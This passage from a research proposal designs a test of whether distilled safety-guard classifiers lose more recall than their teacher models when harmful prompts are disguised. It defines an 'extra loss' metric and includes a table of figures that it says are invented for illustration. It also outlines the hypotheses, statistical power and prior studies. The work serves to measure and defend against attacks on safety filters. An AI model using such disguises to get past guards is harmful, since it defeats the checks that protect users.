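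Each guard's threshold would be set where it flags 2% of all the harmless prompts, and researchers would also report that rate by category. The main result would be the extra robustness that each student loses:

extra loss = (student's plain recall − disguised recall) − (teacher's plain recall − disguised recall)

The numbers below are invented to show why this differs from finding the lowest score.

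| Category | Teacher, plain | Teacher, disguised | Student, plain | Student, disguised | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 90% | 80% | 88% | 76% | 2 |
| Fraud | 80% | 68% | 76% | 49% | 15 |
| Privacy | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0 |

The student's recall is lowest on privacy, but disguising privacy requests lowers its recall no more than it lowers the teacher's. The student lost robustness mainly on fraud. Any report of how much more recall the student loses than the teacher still has to include the student's recall on undisguised requests, because a student that catches only 10% of those can lose at most 10 percentage points.

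If the image results apply, the extra loss should be largest in the categories that are hardest for students trained on human labels, and it should grow as students get smaller, even with equal training data. If the extra loss appears only with the natural mixture, scarce data is the more likely cause. If every category loses about the same amount, guards behave more like the chat models with a shared refusal mechanism. With 500 prompts per category, the test would have a good chance of detecting an extra loss of seven to nine points, assuming a difference of one verdict, in either direction, on about 30% of prompts.

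Running the test would take much less time than labelling the data. The prompts and their disguised versions come to 48,000 texts. The teacher would process them in about four hours at the 3.4 prompts per second that Cruz Filho and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 8B on a small graphics card.

No study on arXiv appears to meet all these conditions as of October 2026, though companies may have run similar tests privately. Cruz Filho and colleagues come closest, but they used a fixed threshold and did not publish results under attack for each harm category. *Poly-Guard* reports results under attack by category, but the five guards it tests this way do not include a teacher and its student. Young reports results only by type of attack. The quickest test would be to disguise the 1,176 AILuminate prompts that Cruz Filho and colleagues used and rerun their teacher and students on them, with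 thresholds matched on their 600 harmless prompts.
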